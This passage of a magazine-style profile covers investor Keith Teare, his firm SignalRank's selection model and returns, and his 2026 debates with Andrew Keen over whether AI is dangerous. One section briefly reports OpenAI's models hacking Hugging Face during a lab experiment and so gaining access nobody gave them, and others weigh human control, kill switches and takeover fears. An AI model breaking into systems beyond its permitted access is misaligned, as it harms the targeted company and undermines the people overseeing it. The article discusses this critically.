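The rule depends mostly on who has already invested. According to Metacast's *Indexing Venture Capital with Rob Hodgkinson*, a podcast page about SignalRank's head of investments, the company bets on investors' track records rather than on founders or their presentations. Fundable's *SignalRank* reports that the company trained its models on more than 50 million data points about over a million funding rounds, and uses them to look for the top 5 per cent of Series B rounds. SignalRank accepts missing many good companies as long as most of those it picks do well.

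In May 2025 SignalRank released a fourth version of the model, which combines hand-written rules with machine learning. SignalRank said in a press release, *SignalRank Announces v4 of Investment Selection Model* (Finance Magnates, 2025), that the model could reject up to 87 per cent of Series B rounds. That leaves at least 13 per cent, many more than the top 5 per cent.

After choosing a company, SignalRank still needs a way to invest in it, because the best funding rounds are usually closed to newcomers. It gains access through seed funds, which often have a "pro rata" right to buy enough new shares to keep their percentage of a company. A fund with 5 per cent of a company that raises $100 million could buy $5 million of the new shares, but many small funds do not have that much to spare. SignalRank puts up the money and gives the seed fund 20 per cent of any profit. If the $5 million of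 shares later sold for $15 million, the seed fund would receive $2 million without risking any more money.

SignalRank said in *Why our access is improving* (2025) that more than 200 seed managers were showing it over 100 opportunities a month. It also admitted that it had invested in only two of the ten Series B rounds its model ranked highest in 2024, and in two of the top ten in the first three months of 2025, including the first-placed Together AI. A handful of companies produce most of the returns in venture capital, so missing these rounds could cost SignalRank a lot. The opportunities it is offered may also be biased, since seed funds have most reason to share the rights they cannot or do not want to use themselves.

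SignalRank's backers include the venture investor Tim Draper, Intel's chief executive Lip-Bu Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive Garry Tan and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. Databases list different amounts for its Series A: $15 million in StartupIntros' *Series A funding round for SignalRank raising $15M in May 2025* (2025) and $11.5 million in Signalbase's *SignalRank Secures $11.545M in Series A Funding*.

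Individuals could also invest. In October 2024 Alto, a platform for retirement savings, offered a stake for at least $25,000 to accredited investors, who must meet US tests of wealth or expertise (Alto, 2024). Alto's *SignalRank Venture Capital AC SPV* lists fees of 2 per cent at the start and 0.25 per cent a year, plus the seed funds' share of the profits. That offering has closed. SignalRank hopes eventually to list its index on a stock exchange so that ordinary investors can buy it.

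The most impressive number in SignalRank's publicity, a six-fold return over five years, comes from a back-test. The company applied its new model to funding rounds from 2012 to 2020 and calculated what the chosen investments would have earned. Teare said this beat "any known Series B investor". But the people who built the model could already know how those years had turned out, and some of the five-year periods ended in the boom of 2021. Picking a company in a back-test is also much easier than being allowed to invest in its funding round. SignalRank warned in the announcement that a back-test is not a promise of performance.

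The actual results are more modest. SignalRank made 35 investments between May 2023 and May 2025. It valued its 2023 investments at 1.26 times their cost and its 2024 investments at 1.2 times. It said this put it in the top tenth of comparable investments, but Finance Magnates' copy of the announcement does not identify the comparison group. Both multiples are also paper values, and Carta, which publishes data on venture funds, warned in 2026 that such multiples do not represent cash.

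An investment growing steadily toward six times its cost in five years would have reached about 1.7 to 2 times its cost by the age of the 2023 group. But venture investments rarely grow steadily, and earlier versions of the model chose these companies, so the shortfall does not prove the new model wrong. A result of 1.26 times is also not bad so early, given that the median fund started in 2021 stood at 1.24 times in early 2026, according to Carta.

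No newer performance figures have come to light. The database VCBacked lists 39 companies in SignalRank's portfolio. One raised its Series B in January 2026, so SignalRank seems to have kept investing, though more slowly. AI is the most common category, with 12 companies, so Teare has a financial interest in the industry he writes about every week.

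## How the newsletter took shape and turned to AI

*That Was The Week* is older than SignalRank, probably by about five years. Issue 319, *Down, Down, Deeper, and Down*, can be dated to July 2022 from its news items, which include Amazon's purchase of the health-care company One Medical. If Teare numbered the issues from one and never missed a week, the first went out in mid-2016. Substack, the publishing service that now carries the newsletter, opened only in 2017, so he would have had to send the earliest issues some other way. Reletter counts 628 issues up to May 2026, but its total includes video summaries and notices to subscribers, so it does not help date the first issue.

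### An investor's reading list

The July 2022 issue opened with an editorial by Teare, followed by eight "essays of the week" by other people, four news stories, a startup of the week and a tweet. For most articles he printed an extract and linked to the rest. On Fridays he recorded a video and e-mailed it to paying subscribers. A podcast later accompanied the video, and the newsletter's description on Apple Podcasts offers free subscribers six months of the paid version.

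That issue was about venture capital in a falling market. Teare argued that early-stage investors had little to fear, because their companies would take years to sell or float anyway. He supported this with SignalRank's figures on funding rounds that included its top-rated investors, where the typical Series B had recovered to about $60 million in June. The figures came from Crunchbase, a database company that was also his startup of the week. He also told readers that nobody could offer him enough for a share of SignalRank. He was open about all this, but his readers were getting an investor's view of his own market. Only one of the eight essays was about AI, and it discussed how companies could use AI to help make decisions as well as predictions.

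Teare's partner in the weekly conversation, Andrew Keen, made his name with books critical of the internet, such as *The Internet Is Not the Answer*. His interview show began on TechCrunch in 2010, according to Keen On America's *Anthropic Trounces OpenAI with Its Papal Pivot*. Teare says he set up TechCrunch TV, so they may have met there, but that is a guess. Keen's show notes are the fullest record of what Teare argued in 2026. Keen openly disagrees with most of it, so Teare's quoted words are better evidence than Keen's paraphrases.

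Judging by their episode titles, Teare and Keen turned to AI in 2023. Around April, when BuzzFeed News closed, Keen was already calling their conversation on Keen On America a "regular weekly show", and they were discussing the end of magazines and DVDs and the troubles of Twitter. In May Teare called talk of regulating AI absurd and impractical. Some months later he accepted that AI might be the most important development in technology since the internet. Other episodes discussed the benefits and drawbacks of "abundant artificial intelligence" and "the beginning of the end of the pre AI age". In November, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back, Teare described the quarrel as a fight between capitalism and anti-capitalism.

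By November 2025 nearly the whole newsletter was about AI. One issue that month covered Google's new chip, the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, China's lead in open AI models and the fight over copyright. It also had an item on venture capital concentrating in fewer funds and companies. In his summary on Apple Podcasts, Teare calls the idea of an AI "race" misleading because the innovation has no finish line, and describes the boom as a new industrial system rather than a software bubble.

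### What Teare means by "not dangerous"

Around April 2026, Teare wrote an editorial criticizing an Economist video about the five men who run the big AI companies. He thought judging an industry by its chief executives was like judging a film by the personality of its leading actor. In Keen On's *Let's Just Say It Out Loud*, he said that "AI is not dangerous" and blamed the fear of it on the media and on executives who talk too much about doom. He said Americans are receptive to this fear because they have good reason to be gloomy about the economy, while people in China trust AI more because economic progress has made them optimistic.

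He gave fuller reasons in mid-May, in Keen On's *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?*. Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, worried that AI might disrupt the labour market, cause political upheaval, harm people's mental health and thinking, help malicious people, or develop aims of its own and kill everyone.

Teare said that a large language model trains on words and builds a statistical map of how closely each word goes with others. When someone asks a question, it calculates an answer one word at a time. He compared it to a very big, very fast calculator, with no awareness and no plan. People decide what the system can access, he said, so it can send e-mail only if they give it access to e-mail. He concluded that "the dangers are human, not AI," because any harm can be traced back to a person.

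He also said the warnings themselves deserved suspicion. Whenever a big technological change has uncertain results, he said, somebody finds a way to make money from doubt. He granted that the fears would not sell if they were unreasonable. His examples were nuclear power and climate change, but climate change is a poor example because the warnings about it were broadly right.

Rauch objected that neurons are dumb too, yet a brain full of them produces a mind. Teare replied that people still decide what AI may do. But Rauch had asked whether simple parts could add up to something with aims of its own, and even good human control does not show that they can't. The calculator comparison is also out of date, because developers no longer train models only to predict text. They also reward models for completing long tasks, such as repairing software, which teaches a model to pursue a goal through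 many steps whether or not it is aware of anything.

Teare's argument about access is much better, and it does not depend on the calculator. Even a brilliant system cannot send a message without a connection to the outside world. People who control the connections can limit the damage from a system whose inner workings they do not understand. It also makes sense to hold them responsible when they connect it carelessly. Someone could accept Rauch's point about neurons and still agree with this argument.

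Teare's position is less startling than his slogan suggests. He and Rauch agreed that people may well use AI irresponsibly. Teare also expects serious disruption to employment. He said that legal, accounting and junior consulting work is already going, and that jobs will disappear even though work will not. He therefore accepts a good part of at least two of the five worries. In April, by Keen's paraphrase, he had denied that AI was dangerous even "in the wrong hands". In May he said that "what's dangerous is what a human does with AI", which places the danger entirely in how people use it. The May version is in his own words and probably closer to what he thinks. But explosives are also harmless until somebody sets them off, and governments still license them.

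### Agents that went through the door

The argument about access was tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a laboratory experiment. According to Keen On's *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?*, Teare responded that OpenAI had caught, stopped and reported the break-in faster than any regulator could have done. He may well be right, and this is a reasonable argument for leaving the first line of supervision to the companies. But it does little to show that AI is harmless, because OpenAI had to stop its own models from attacking another company.

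The break-in is also hard to reconcile with what he had told Rauch, that AI cannot take an action that people have not permitted. Teare could fairly say that people had set up the test, but a model that can hack can also get access that nobody gave it, so the people who set up a system no longer decide alone what it can access. His point about the speed of OpenAI's response does not address this. On 13 September, in Keen On's *Shut Up or Shut Down?* (2026), he repeated that "AI is not dangerous, period", arguing that AI does not exist as an independent actor.

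### Warnings as a business strategy

Teare, who considers AI harmless, argues that the people who build it keep warning about it because the warnings are good for business. He reads those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a sales pitch for the government to back Anthropic without controlling it, on the grounds that AI is too dangerous to leave to anyone else. He prefers Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who in Teare's view admits a risk and then explains what he is doing about it.

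In late June, under a supposedly voluntary arrangement, the US Commerce Department told OpenAI and Anthropic that they needed its approval for the customers who bought their most advanced models. Teare wrote in an editorial, which Keen quoted in *Payback's a Bitch, Baby!*, that the companies had "invited the government into the room" and that it now behaved as if it owned "the door, the guest list, the schedule". He argued that the rules they had wanted in order to keep competitors out now applied to them. In July he made the same complaint about a bill in Congress, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported, to require a kill switch. A kill switch is a human guardrail of the kind he had recommended to Rauch, so he must be objecting to the law imposing it.

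He is suspicious of Anthropic's revenue figures as well as its warnings. In May he said the figures would look different once auditors had checked them, and Keen noted that he offered no proof. He called the newest Claude model "fantastic", however, and said it had taken an hour to rebuild a valuation process at SignalRank, work that would have taken days by hand.

By September, Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk were all calling for a slowdown, which Teare thought incoherent. With self-improvement, he said, "there's no speedometer. It's either on or off." He argued that if AI systems can improve themselves through a process that nobody can control and that will have malicious results, slowing down only delays the disaster, and the logical course is to ban the technology and close the companies. If people can control the process, he saw no reason to slow down.

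This argument works against anyone who believes that control is impossible. But most people who want a slowdown think control may be possible and want time to work out how to achieve it. Keen's objection was more practical. He said that governments almost always compromise, and that the American economy now depends too heavily on AI for anyone to switch it off.

Teare also said that AI could threaten humanity only by getting hold of biological or nuclear weapons, and called the chain of events this would require "fantastical". Keen answered that people would once have said the same about flying hijacked planes into the World Trade Center. "9/11 is one airplane," Teare replied. The attackers hijacked four, but he presumably meant that an attack on that scale would not come close to ending humanity. That is true, but it leaves out the many disasters that would be worse than 9/11 without ending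 humanity.

Teare said the slowdown was an attempt by the established companies to contain open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and run. That motive is plausible, since rules that are expensive to follow favour firms that can afford them, but a warning can be both profitable and correct. Teare also has an interest of his own. SignalRank has invested in Together AI, which rents out computing power for open-source models, and the rest of its portfolio would also suffer if strict rules slowed the industry down. Nothing suggests that he took up his opinions for that reason, since he already opposed regulation in 2023.

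### Who should own it

In June, Teare did not think that everything would turn out well if left alone. He called AI "successful capitalism" next to "unsuccessful government", because no party had a plan for sharing the benefits. In Keen On's *D-Day for AI* (2026), he proposed an "Institute of the Future", where politicians such as Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren would work out a plan with Musk and Altman. His model was ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names. He gave Sanders and Warren credit for having the conversation, although he dislikes their plans to tax or part-nationalise the AI companies.

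Keen thought the institute was technocratic and pointed out that its proposed members agree on very little and that Musk and Altman hate each other. He wanted new political parties instead. The choice of ICANN is also weak because ICANN manages internet names and addresses. Dividing an industry's wealth is a much more political job, and the people who lost out would want a vote.

When Keen asked what authority he had to speak on these subjects, Teare cited a PhD from the University of Kent on why capitalism never stands still. The university's page on him lists a bachelor's degree and an honorary doctorate but no PhD, so the evidence for it is Teare's own statement, as Keen reported it.

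In July he had a more definite proposal, that every important AI company should put some of its shares into a "Human Wealth Fund" for all citizens, modelled on Norway's sovereign wealth fund. Keen On's *Who Owns Intelligence?* explains the reasoning by comparing AI to bottled water. The intelligence in an AI model comes from the common experience of humanity, so no company can own it, just as no company can own the world's water. Private companies may still bottle it and charge for the bottle, which Teare thinks they will do better than governments, but they should give citizens a stake in return. The idea resembles RealNames, which also charged for the use of words it had not invented, though Teare does not draw the comparison himself.

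Keen doubted that rival billionaires would cooperate or give away anything valuable, and the Norwegian example strengthens his case. Norway's fund holds the state's oil and gas income, which comes from heavy taxes and partial public ownership of the industry. Teare rejects these methods when Sanders and Warren suggest them. The fund helps pay for the government budget and gives citizens no shares. Teare's version would need either a law making the companies contribute or a great deal of goodwill from them, and in May he had said that he wanted companies to grow fast and make profits and that "there's nothing more to it".

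By August he wanted less from government than he had in June. The economist Daron Acemoglu had called for "pro-worker AI", with more public planning of the transition. In Keen On's *Let Them Eat Intelligence* Teare called the idea "complete bullshit" and a "fetishization of workers". He would rather see the working class end, with AI making expert knowledge available to everyone. Keen asked him three times what government should do in the meantime. "Allow it to happen," Teare finally said. Keen replied that people without jobs would also lack wages, health care, housing and even food, and that intelligence does not supply these. The wealth fund is the obvious answer, but it would have to be in place before the jobs disappeared.

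### A book in a week and an artificial Keen

Teare also uses the AI note-taking software Granola to give subscribers a summary of each week's video transcript. They can click on any point to read the conversation behind it. When OpenAI released an image generator in 2025 that could combine pictures with text, Teare told Keen in an episode of Keen On America that AI was about to sweep away the publishing industry. Keen doubted the tool's creative value. He used Claude to write the episode's 100-word summary.

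In June 2026, while Keen was travelling in Europe, Teare recorded the weekly show with an artificial Andrew Keen. The real Keen found it "chillingly authentic" and joked that it sounded more interesting than he did. It demonstrated the technology well, but it was odd for a show that depends on a sceptic to argue with Teare, because Teare now controlled both sides of the argument.

The following month he turned an editorial called "Who Owns Intelligence" into a book of the same name in under a week, writing it with AI. Keen suggested that such a book might take something away from its author. Teare disagreed: "It's a realization of my individual self, not an alienation of it." He said the enemies of AI were mostly good people, including authors and workers, caught up in a change they had not chosen. He compared them with the journalists of 1994, recalling that when Cyberia opened, the BBC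 only wanted to ask him about online pornography.

In September Teare described how he had worked on a book called *The Human Dividend*, which may be *Who Owns Intelligence* under another title. He said he followed the process the journalist Kevin Roose had used for *The AGI Chronicles*, in which the author works out the structure and then lets AI do much of the labour. This account supports Teare's claim to the ideas in *Who Owns Intelligence*, which he had already set out in the editorial, but it is less clear how much of the prose he wrote.
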